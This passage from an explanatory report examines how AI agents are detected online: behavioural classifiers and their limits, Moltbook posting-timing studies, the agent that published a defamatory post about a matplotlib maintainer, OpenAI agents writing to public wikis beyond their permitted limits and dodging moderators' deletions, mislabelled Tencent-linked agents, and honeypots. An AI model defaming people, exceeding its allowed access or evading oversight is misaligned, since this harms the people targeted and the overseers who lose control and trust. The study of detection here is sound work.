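The human sessions are also an imperfect comparison, because they came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, logged in and read Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the measures most affected by this difference, such as typing speed, the classifiers still identified every agent. But different software recorded the people and the agents, which may explain part of the difference in mouse events.

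### Would it work on a real site?

These scores depend on a small and unusual set of people. Wang and colleagues' volunteers were undergraduates at one university. The paper describes a plain random split of the sessions, so the classifier was probably trained on other sessions from most of the students it was tested on. Kang and colleagues' 30 participants all used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but gave them nearly identical technical traces. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves, on two Linux computers.

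None of these studies gives a separate result for phones. Touchscreen users don't move a pointer before they tap, so the jump that exposed all seven of Wang and colleagues' agents is normal on a phone.

A detector that wrongly flags none of the 30 people in a test could still have a false positive rate of almost 10%. On the forum, that rate would produce more than 900 false alarms, alongside at most 100 correct ones.

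Agents are hardest to recognise when they run on a user's own computer. Three of Wang and colleagues' agents had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, because the fingerprint mostly described the Mac. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students were using different computers, and the researchers warn that agents and people could well share fingerprints in practice. Fayolle and colleagues ran agents and human visits on the same two computers, and the browser traces still separated them. This evidence is more convincing, although two computers are far too few to represent the public.

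In all these experiments, each session was either entirely human or entirely automated. A real user might log in, read for a while, ask Claude for Chrome to fill in a form and then take over again. The mouse and keyboard activity could look human for ten minutes and automated for one, so any single label for the whole visit would be partly wrong.

### New tasks and new versions

A classifier can also learn the details of a test site instead of an agent's habits. Wang and colleagues checked for this by training on two of their three tasks and testing on the third.

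| Task left out of training | F1 from behaviour | F1 from behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The classifier had scored 0.999 from behaviour alone when it knew all three tasks. Some of the drop from that score may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a site operator who only wants to know whether a visitor is human. Adding the browser traces restored most of the score, but for agents on local computers the traces partly identified the researchers' machines, so they would help less with the same agents on computers the classifier had never seen.

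Kang and colleagues' perfect score may also depend on their site's design. Their behavioural data included which pages a visitor opened, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern all skipped the last page in every run. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer passed over a panel. These clues are useful on a site built to produce them, but the residents' forum has no such panel.

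Agents also change over time. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during Wang and colleagues' data collection, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. ChatGPT pasted its text in Wang and colleagues' data but typed it character by character in Kang and colleagues' data. The two studies may have tested different versions or products, but a rule that looked for pasted text would have missed the agent that typed. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents, and they expect it to need regular updates.

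Detection also has to be fast. Kang and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests, which is too low to justify blocking visitors as they arrive. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier took about a minute to reach its best performance, and using behaviour alone took about three. Most of their agents finished the whole task within three minutes, so by then an agent would already have posted its reply on the forum.

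### The behavioural twin

Canale and Soulis (2026) say in *Detecting Shadow AI* that even a detector with perfect data about behaviour has a limit. They studied how an employer could find agents that staff had installed on company computers without approval. They call these agents unsanctioned, although many do exactly what the employee asked.

Seen from inside the computer, an agent's activity resembles that of ordinary software. The agent keeps a connection open to a remote service, where the language model runs, and executes commands between messages. When a programmer installs a software package, for example, the installer also downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands to set them up.

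Canale and Soulis imagine replacing an agent's language model with some other online service and leaving everything else the same. The result, which they call the agent's behavioural twin, is an ordinary script that starts the same programs and makes the same number of connections at the same times.

In their notation, β(*p*) is everything a program *p* does, and ι(*p*) is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if:

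β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*)

Suppose an agent *a* and a script *b* behave identically. A detector *f* that looks only at behaviour receives the same input from both, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), and it must either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. More data about behaviour can't help, because the two don't differ in any of it.

The researchers tested this on one Windows computer with 12 simple agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs, repeating each test five times. Two rules based only on connections and commands flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checked whether the remote service was a known provider of language models, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. It did worse with agents that ran only occasionally, detecting them in about one scan in three. The researchers built both the detector and the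 agents, and they say the test is too small to rank detectors.

Canale and Soulis also point out that real programs rarely behave exactly like agents. A language model sends its answer in small pieces, and an agent tends to act soon after the last piece arrives. A detector that measured this timing might separate many agents from ordinary scripts by behaviour alone. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules, so it is still unclear how large the problem is in practice.

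The same limit applies to a website. Fayolle and colleagues could tell agents from real scripts driven by Playwright and two similar programs, but largely through known marks of automation and default settings, such as the size of the browser window. Those differences come from how somebody set up the software, and they would disappear if an agent and a script had the same set-up and took the same steps.

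An employer can resolve the doubt by checking which service the program contacts, but the forum sees only the visitor's connection to its own site. The forum would need the visitor to identify itself, for instance by signing its requests.

Even that identity would not show whose goal an account serves, because an agent following the consultant's instructions and one that adopted the cause unasked could run the same software and leave identical traces.

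## Is the agent acting alone, or is a person directing it?

Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit but reserved for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People who wanted to post there had to pass for machines, which is the reverse of what most website operators worry about.

Most members of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Accounts discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to be inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

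Investigators soon found people behind much of the activity on Moltbook. The security company Wiz discovered that the site had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents it claimed. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the open database to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on Moltbook.

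A person might therefore have written a post about rebellion and submitted it under an agent's name, told an agent to write it, or left the agent to post by itself. In the last two cases a language model writes the text, so a text detector should label both as AI. Agents also post through a programming interface, which leaves no mouse movements to examine. Li looked for evidence in the timing of the posts instead.

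### Measuring how regular the posts are

OpenClaw includes a scheduler, called the heartbeat, which starts the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. Li reports that Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more. An agent left alone should then post at fairly even intervals, but a person may prompt it at any time and make the intervals irregular.

Li collected all 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days and put each author's posts in order of time. For every author with at least five posts, Li calculated the gaps between them, discarding any under one second as duplicates. Comments didn't count, because an OpenClaw agent can reply immediately when another user mentions it. The measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

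CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Dividing by the average makes different schedules comparable. An agent that posts exactly every four hours and one that posts exactly once a day both have a CoV of 0.

Suppose an agent posts at midnight, 4:00, 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00. Its gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours, so the standard deviation and the CoV are both 0. A second agent posts on schedule at midnight, 4:00, 8:00 and 12:00, but its owner also prompts a post at 5:00. Its gaps are 4, 1, 3 and 4 hours, with an average of 3. They differ from that average by 1, −2, 0 and 1. The squares of these differences average 1.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.22 and the CoV is 1.22 / 3, or 0.41. (A common variant of the formula gives 0.47.)

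Li sorted the authors into five groups:

| CoV | Li's label | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

The method still classifies the second agent as regular, although a person prompted one of its five posts. At best, the method can detect frequent prompting, and it would easily miss a single instruction, even one that produced a widely shared post.

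### Where the famous posts came from

Li treats the two regular groups (15.3% of these authors) as autonomous and the two irregular groups (54.8%) as influenced by people. These shares cover only 9,838 authors. The other 46,094, or 82% of the total, had posted fewer than five times.

Li then found the earliest appearance of six themes that had attracted attention and checked how regularly the account behind each one posted. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness first came from accounts that posted irregularly. The first anti-human post came from an account in the mixed group, with a CoV of 0.88. Li still attributes that theme to people, because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own suggestions for posts, and the origin of the secret-language claims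 remained unclear.

None of the six themes began with an account that posted on a regular schedule, which Li presents as strong evidence that people were behind them. But Li could classify only four of the six first posters by timing, and four authors picked at random from the 9,838 would include no regular ones about 51% of the time. The first account to use a keyword also may not have started the trend, especially when the keyword is a common word like "existence" or "awareness", both of which Li used for the consciousness theme.

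Four other accounts show that a person can direct automated activity. They wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of those Li had collected by then, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, which would make that person responsible for the campaign even though software posted every comment.

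Li also looked for promotional language, phrases reporting a finished task, and forced talk about being an AI, and examined the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Neither the wording nor the owners' profiles were significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different kind of human influence. It could also mean that some of the signals don't capture human influence at all.

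### What the shutdown can show

The shutdown is therefore Li's main remaining check on the method. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when the site returned on 3 February, every owner had to log their agent in again. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that owners who prompted their agents by hand noticed the restart sooner and reconnected first.

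The shutdown could have produced much of this result. An agent that posted every four hours for about twelve days, except while the site was offline, would have about 60 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown. Its CoV would be about 1.09, so it would count as influenced by people even though nobody had prompted it. The shutdown's start and end times in Li's methods are 68 hours apart, which would raise the agent's CoV to about 1.61.

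Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention any correction for the shutdown. Without one, most agents that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would look irregular, whoever was running them. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the order in which agents returned, writing elsewhere that scheduled agents resumed before people did.

The results for shorter periods also suggest that the overall shares are unreliable. Regular accounts made up 9.2% of active authors from 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. The last two periods came after the shutdown, so the long gap it caused could not make an agent look irregular in those periods.

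Li acknowledges that a direct test was not possible because the study had no posts of known origin. The study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools, and Li warns that errors may remain.

### Why a machine may post irregularly

Lewis (2026) raised the main objection in August, in *Autoreflection*, accepting that a regular rhythm is a sign of automation but arguing that an irregular one doesn't prove a person is involved. An agent may run off schedule because another user mentioned it or because it is retrying a post the site refused. It may stop running because its owner's laptop shuts down or the owner runs out of paid model use. It can also check the site and decide not to post.

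Some of these causes raise the CoV more than others. If an agent checks the site on schedule but randomly skips a share *s* of its chances to post, its CoV over a long period will be about √*s*. Skipping half of them gives 0.71, which puts the agent in the mixed group. Random skipping alone can't push the long-run CoV above 1, but a single long interruption can push an agent's measured CoV past that. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours, perhaps because its owner closed a laptop for a day and a half, has a CoV of about 1.2.

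Bursts of activity also raise the CoV, so Li's method would count them towards human influence, even though they can be a sign of automation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still posting in early March. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, but 26% of all the gaps between their actions were shorter than one second, far too short for someone working by hand. They counted comments as well as posts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) also treats bursts as a sign of automation on a marketplace where agents pay people to do tasks.

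Lewis's evidence casts doubt on one of Li's main examples. Li traces the talk of consciousness to a post of 28 January about error correction in several fields. An account called Dominus probably wrote it, since that account had a post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. A person could not have typed or pasted it that quickly, so software was almost certainly posting for the account, which Li's method classed as irregular.

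Such patterns rule out a person submitting each comment by hand. Lewis goes too far in saying that they rule out human puppeteering, because someone could still have told the agent to discuss consciousness and left it to post the results.

Regular timing also doesn't rule out a person directing the agent, because a person can write a week's posts in advance and have a timer publish them. Li argues that a steady rhythm is hard to fake because it takes sustained effort, but concedes that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals.

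Even the four-hour schedule behind the method is uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote instructions for agents to check Moltbook every 30 minutes. The site changed its instructions several times, which may explain the difference. The regular accounts in Li's data posted a median of 11.3 times a day, about once every two hours, so many were probably not on a four-hour schedule. This uncertainty doesn't affect the CoV, which works for any interval.

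Regular timing is still useful evidence of automation. If an account posts at the same interval day and night for a week, software is very probably doing the posting. Irregular timing alone is weak evidence of a person, and Li's 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of how many accounts people were directing. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which applies the idea to online markets, claims only that regular timing is evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

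### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a dispute over a few lines of code raised the same question about a single agent. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to the library through an account called crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the project had labelled the task a "Good first issue", meaning it was suitable for newcomers.

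Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires the involvement of a person who understands any new code. The agent then researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology.

On 12 February, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that probably no human had told the agent to do it. He had little direct evidence for this. He knew what the agent had published and that people often left OpenClaw agents unattended, but not who ran this one, which model it used or what was in its "soul document", the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. He asked the operator to contact him.

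The following week, Shambaugh published a record of what the account had done on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, and the length of the session makes that hard to dispute. But an operator could have sent an instruction in a few seconds, and the record could not show whether that had happened before the attack. Shambaugh said it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

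Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses this kind of pattern to identify human posters, who are mostly absent overnight. He didn't think the method worked here, because the agent was often replying to people in the United States and so was most active when they were.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" (also reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator claimed to have sent mostly short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

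The operator also shared the soul document, which called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be an asshole.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack without instruction or approval. Long posts had appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, and their style differed from the operator's misspelt statement. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, since the operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours and might have invented the soul document.

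He gave the remaining 5% to a person posing as an AI, partly because he understood Li's study to say that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Li's figure is the share of classified authors with irregular timing, so it doesn't support that claim.

These odds are one well-informed person's judgement, and much of the new evidence came from an operator with a motive to play down their part. The full log of messages between the operator and the agent might have settled whether anyone ordered the attack, but Shambaugh had no access to it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

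### Acting alone on somebody else's goal

Even if nobody ordered the attack, the agent may have been pursuing its operator's goal. The operator had asked it to get fixes into scientific software, and Shambaugh was blocking it. The agent could have chosen to shame him publicly as a way to complete that task.

The soul document makes this harder to judge. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the attack was a foreseeable result of that instruction. If the agent added the line, there is a better case that it had acquired a goal of its own. OpenClaw's standard document includes an invitation for agents to edit it, and the operator said they didn't know when the line had appeared. Shambaugh thinks both the operator and the agent probably contributed to the document. Testing whether a goal is the agent's own requires different methods from testing whether a person was directing it at the time,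 and this also applies to agents found on public wikis.

Lewis describes a Moltbook agent, eudaemon_0, that published 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly a fifth of the gaps between its comments were under one second, so it was almost certainly automated. It posted mostly about how agents could trust one another, and its user had it building a security tool to help them do so. The agent apparently needed no prompting to post, but its main subject came from its user's project.

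The goal may also come from someone other than the operator. Moltbook's agents download a checklist from the site and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became an explicit step on the checklist. An operator could leave an agent alone for a month, and it would still be following instructions from the people who ran Moltbook.

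Posts about consciousness may have a similar source. When Lewis checked OpenClaw's standard soul document later in 2026, it began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Lewis thinks material like this explains the agents' reflective tone better than the models' training does. An agent that reads that line every time it starts and then posts about becoming conscious may be following a suggestion in its template without any prompt from its owner.

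## How have unsanctioned agents been found on the open internet?

In August 2026, researchers looked for AI agents on a site meant for people, the reverse of the search for hidden people on Moltbook. The site, DseWiki, is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in a decade, but AI agents edited it more than 15,000 times between May and July 2026.

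The site's moderator was the first to notice the agents' posts and was already deleting them as spam on 2 June, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching for unauthorised agents, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They had asked a language model, Kimi K3, which kinds of software an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to, and its list included old wikis. Because they started by guessing where agents could leave messages, they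 didn't need to know in advance what the messages would look like.

They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task that involved looking up answers on the web, and that the agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it. The agents used the wiki to share answers.

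Published counts differ. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across several sites, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki. TechSpot reports 14,666 edits under 3,103 names for the published dataset. Every count is incomplete because the wiki doesn't reliably keep very short edits and some deleted pages are lost.

### What pointed to OpenAI

Thirteen thousand edits in a week averages one every 47 seconds, day and night. That pace is good evidence that the edits were automated, but an ordinary spam program could match it.

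The content of the messages makes it unlikely that a spam program wrote them. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted later. A person could have thought of that, but could not also have written the messages that thousands of other accounts were posting about their own tasks. A language model is the most plausible source of both the number of messages and the improvisation.

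The tasks suggested that an AI developer was running the agents. Each agent usually had to answer five related questions, and many agents had identical ones. In the researchers' examples, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, more than 40 minutes to prepare for the next, and then 65 seconds to answer it. Companies set tasks like this to train or test models, though the format doesn't reveal which company. The researchers couldn't find the questions in any public test, so it's less likely that an outsider was running a known benchmark.

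About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone could have chosen these names, including a hoaxer who wanted to embarrass OpenAI, but a hoax of this size would be strange on a wiki that almost nobody read.

Network addresses are harder to fake. On DseWiki, 98.5% of the apparent agent edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other organisations. If OpenAI were certain to have used Azure for this work, and any other possible operator had a one-in-five chance of doing so, the addresses would multiply the odds that OpenAI was the operator by five. That would be useful evidence, but far from conclusive.

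Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from a second set of addresses. These belonged to ChatGPT-User, the tool that OpenAI's models use to open web pages on demand. OpenAI publishes the tool's addresses, so the researchers could check them, and they counted 380,901 such requests in June alone. This is the best technical evidence that the models were OpenAI's, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was running them, because its customers' requests go through the same tool.

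One of collusion.wiki's arguments that OpenAI was the operator is that few outsiders would pay to run thousands of agents for six weeks. Another is that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

From 21 June, 13 addresses registered to OpenAI opened the wiki's pages in a pattern that looked human. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because their activity was very similar, which is weaker evidence than a registration. The agents stopped editing on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days.

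The visits alone are weak evidence, since employees might have come to see who was using the company's name. The timing is stronger evidence, because an operator who discovered the activity and switched the agents off would produce this sequence. But the run could also have been scheduled to end that day. The July edits were on a different topic, so whatever ended the June activity did not stop every agent.

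OpenAI's acknowledgement settled most of the remaining doubt about whether the agents were its own and unsanctioned, but it did not establish whether they had goals of their own. The company first said that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it then described the "wiki incident" as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity, but two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for weeks.

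### If the agents had not named themselves

The pace, the tasks and the addresses would have pointed to AI agents running on OpenAI's models even without the names. The visits and the sudden stop would still have suggested that OpenAI was the operator. But identifying the developer this way would have been possible only because DseWiki publishes its visitors' addresses, which most sites keep private. Without the names or the addresses, outsiders would have had thousands of messages about test questions and no good way to tell which developer's agents had written them.

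The wiki's inactivity also made detection easier. When a site normally gets about two edits a year, almost all the edits in a burst of thousands come from the same source, so the base rate is close to 100% and false alarms hardly matter. An agent that posted once an evening on the residents' forum, under a name that could belong to a neighbour, would not stand out this way.

### Searching for the same agents elsewhere

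Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and reused phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He belongs to the Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon reported likely agent activity on at least 14 sites.

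*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, by Satter and Seetharaman, reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Many looked for strings of data that appeared on both DseWiki and another site at around the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

These matches vary in strength. The same long string of data is very unlikely to appear on two sites by chance, so it suggests a common source. A similar username is weaker evidence, and a shared topic is weaker still, because a student might also look up cancer rates in Iowa. Even an exact match only links two sets of posts and doesn't show who ran the agents.

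The agents were found mostly on obscure sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry course, hobby sites, text-sharing sites and link shorteners run by two universities. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July. Researchers could see on Vanderbilt University's public statistics page that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times.

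Estimates of the number of further sites ranged from at least 10 to 23. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to put the number above 10. Many finds are only a few posts, and the volunteers can usually see the posts but not the network addresses behind them. Several site owners did not reply to questions. When Axios reported on the search, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

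Once the names and phrases were public, anyone could produce a convincing fake by pasting them into an open wiki. A post reliably dated before 4 September is therefore much better evidence than a later one.

Searching by name and phrase is also more likely to find agents that resemble those already found. The method could trace one swarm across dozens of sites and miss other swarms on those same sites. Investigators can partly correct for this by starting from other records. The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours on public data and reported 55 more websites that OpenAI's agents had probed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI's runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*.

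A site's owner can check private records too. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported unauthorised edits by agents it linked to OpenAI. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation found the activity itself rather than learning of it from OpenAI. The edits were tests that ordinary readers could not see, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026), so volunteers reading the articles would have missed them. The agents had also sent millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May.

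### Agents that gave the wrong name

In a case from China, the agents did name themselves, but the name was probably false. The Swarmchasers were watching urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses in a remote browser and publishes a record of each scan. Between 28 September and 8 October, they counted more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. A typical task was to find out which gate of Chengdu Zoo most Amap users went to.

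On the busiest day, 211 of 1,810 scans carried the label "claude", the name of Anthropic's models. The researchers compared the agents' code with code from several models and found it closer to Hunyuan, made by the Chinese company Tencent, and to GLM, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. They also asked Hy3, a Hunyuan model, what it was, and the answer was Claude in 29 of 36 attempts, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026). A model can therefore misidentify itself even when nobody has instructed it to.

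The agents sent their results to temporary online inboxes, which gave the researchers better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the 16 readable inboxes were created from Tencent's cloud service. One request reached its inbox 35 seconds before the address appeared anywhere public, so only the system that created the inbox could have known where to send it.

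Requests also passed through an intermediary server called "hysandbox-ats". The "hy" suggested Hunyuan, but a server's operator can give it any name. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) gives two further reasons why the attribution was still preliminary: anyone can rent space on Tencent's cloud, and no record identified the model.

The researchers then noticed an agent using the word "fleet", their own term for the group, which suggested that agents were reading their report. They added text to the page, invisible to people, that offered help with fetching data and asked each agent for its model, task and operator. Messages began arriving on 7 October. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, one agent replied that it was Claude, running in Anthropic's coding software. The researchers studied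 its writing and thought this unlikely. They suggested that Tencent had given the agents instructions like that software's, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code".

TechRadar's *'Thanks again for your help!'* reports that another agent said it was checking map information but declined to describe its system. So the hidden text was a good way to detect that a language model was reading the page, but the replies were poor evidence of which model it was.

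Tencent later acknowledged that agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during its evaluations, but said the models came from other companies and were not Hunyuan, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. Outsiders have not confirmed this account of the models. If it is true, the network addresses correctly identified the operator, but the server's name and the comparison with Hunyuan's code suggested the wrong model.

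### Decoys built to attract agents

The invisible message worked as an improvised honeypot, a decoy set up to attract intruders and record what they do. A typical honeypot is a server that looks easy to break into. Its owner can't flag a real user by mistake, because it has none, but still has to tell AI agents apart from human attackers and from the many simple programs that scan the internet for weak passwords.

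In 2024, the research organisation Palisade used two tests to find AI agents on the open internet. It hid instructions in the text that its decoy server sent to visitors, and it measured how quickly they replied. A visitor that quickly does what the hidden text asks is probably a language model, because a simple attack program, though fast, can't follow an instruction it wasn't built to expect, and a person takes longer to read the instruction and type an answer.

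Both tests have weaknesses. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions from outside. A model that reasons at length before it acts may be as slow as a person, and an operator can also add a delay. The replies to the Swarmchasers show that hidden text still worked on some agents in October 2026, but an agent that doesn't respond could be a different kind of program or a better-defended model.

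In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a different decoy, a honeypot that imitated the kind of exposed AI systems criminals take over to avoid paying for their own. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Ordinary scanning programs also send such requests, so the total is not a count of agents, and Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved.

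One visitor was clearly an agent, because it sent the decoy its full instructions. The instructions were to steal passwords, install cryptocurrency-mining software, and find more AI systems to take over. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

This gave Symantec a direct record of what the operator had asked for, which the DseWiki researchers lacked. The record suggests that the agent was sanctioned by its operator, since stealing passwords was part of its assignment. A honeypot can catch an agent that is following a criminal's instructions as easily as one that has gone beyond its instructions, and researchers need to see the instructions to tell which they have caught.

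A honeypot also attracts only agents looking for what it appears to offer. OpenAI's agents sought public statistics and somewhere to post, so they might have ignored a decoy built to look like an exposed AI system. DseWiki was an accidental honeypot for them because it was open to edits and almost nobody else was using it.

### Why attackers' agents may be harder to find

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe three difficulties in detecting agents that carry out cyberattacks. All three concern operators with a strong motive to hide.

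Security software often checks for code or behaviour known from earlier attacks, or for activity that departs from a network's normal pattern. Agents can vary what they do, which makes them harder to match to earlier attacks. In 2025, Google found malware called PROMPTFLUX that was designed to use a language model to rewrite its own source code every hour. Agents can also use the same tools as the legitimate agents on a company's network, which makes their activity look less unusual.

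In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see much of the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own model. If an attacker instead sends each step to a different provider, each provider sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. If the attacker runs an openly released model, no provider sees any of the attack.

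The remaining difficulty is the number of attacks. Skilled human attackers can manage only a few operations at once, so security teams can reserve careful investigation for the few sophisticated attacks. Agents could run many such attacks at once, against organisations in different industries and countries that seldom warn each other.

The first difficulty was much smaller with the DseWiki agents. They tried to save their pages from the moderator, but thousands of them worked on similar tasks and repeated the same names and phrases, which made them easier to recognise. The second difficulty was already present, because the wiki had the messages and visitors' addresses, while OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning.

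Mittelsteadt and colleagues also list six questions that detection should answer:

- Is the activity an agent's own or directed by a person?
- Is the agent within its authorised limits?
- Is its behaviour malicious?
- What methods and models does the attack use?
- Is the attack part of a larger campaign?
- Who is responsible for the agent?

An organisation can know that agents are behind some activity and still misjudge whether they are staying within their limits. Before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. According to collusion.wiki, the staff who responded traced the activity to evaluations and decided the run could continue.

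Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose several layers of detection, including honeypots and agent identifiers (verifiable credentials that say which agent is acting and for whom). They argue that even modest improvements in detection can help a lot, because an attacker may need many attempts. An agent that has to make 20 attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, will escape notice about 12% of the time. If the chance of detection per attempt rises to 20%, the agent will escape notice only about 1% of the time. The benefit is smaller if whatever hides one attempt also hides the next.

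### Counting incidents

In a 2026 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 incidents in which AI systems appeared to act against their users' wishes or deceive them. It used conversations and other material that users had posted online.

That method can find behaviour that companies haven't disclosed, but it depends on a user noticing it and posting about it. People are more likely to post a dramatic exchange than a dull one, and some may misunderstand or invent what happened. The count misses any agent that hides successfully. It can also rise because more people are using agents or because the subject is in the news. Nobody can turn 698 into a rate without knowing how many agents were running and how many of their users would report a problem.

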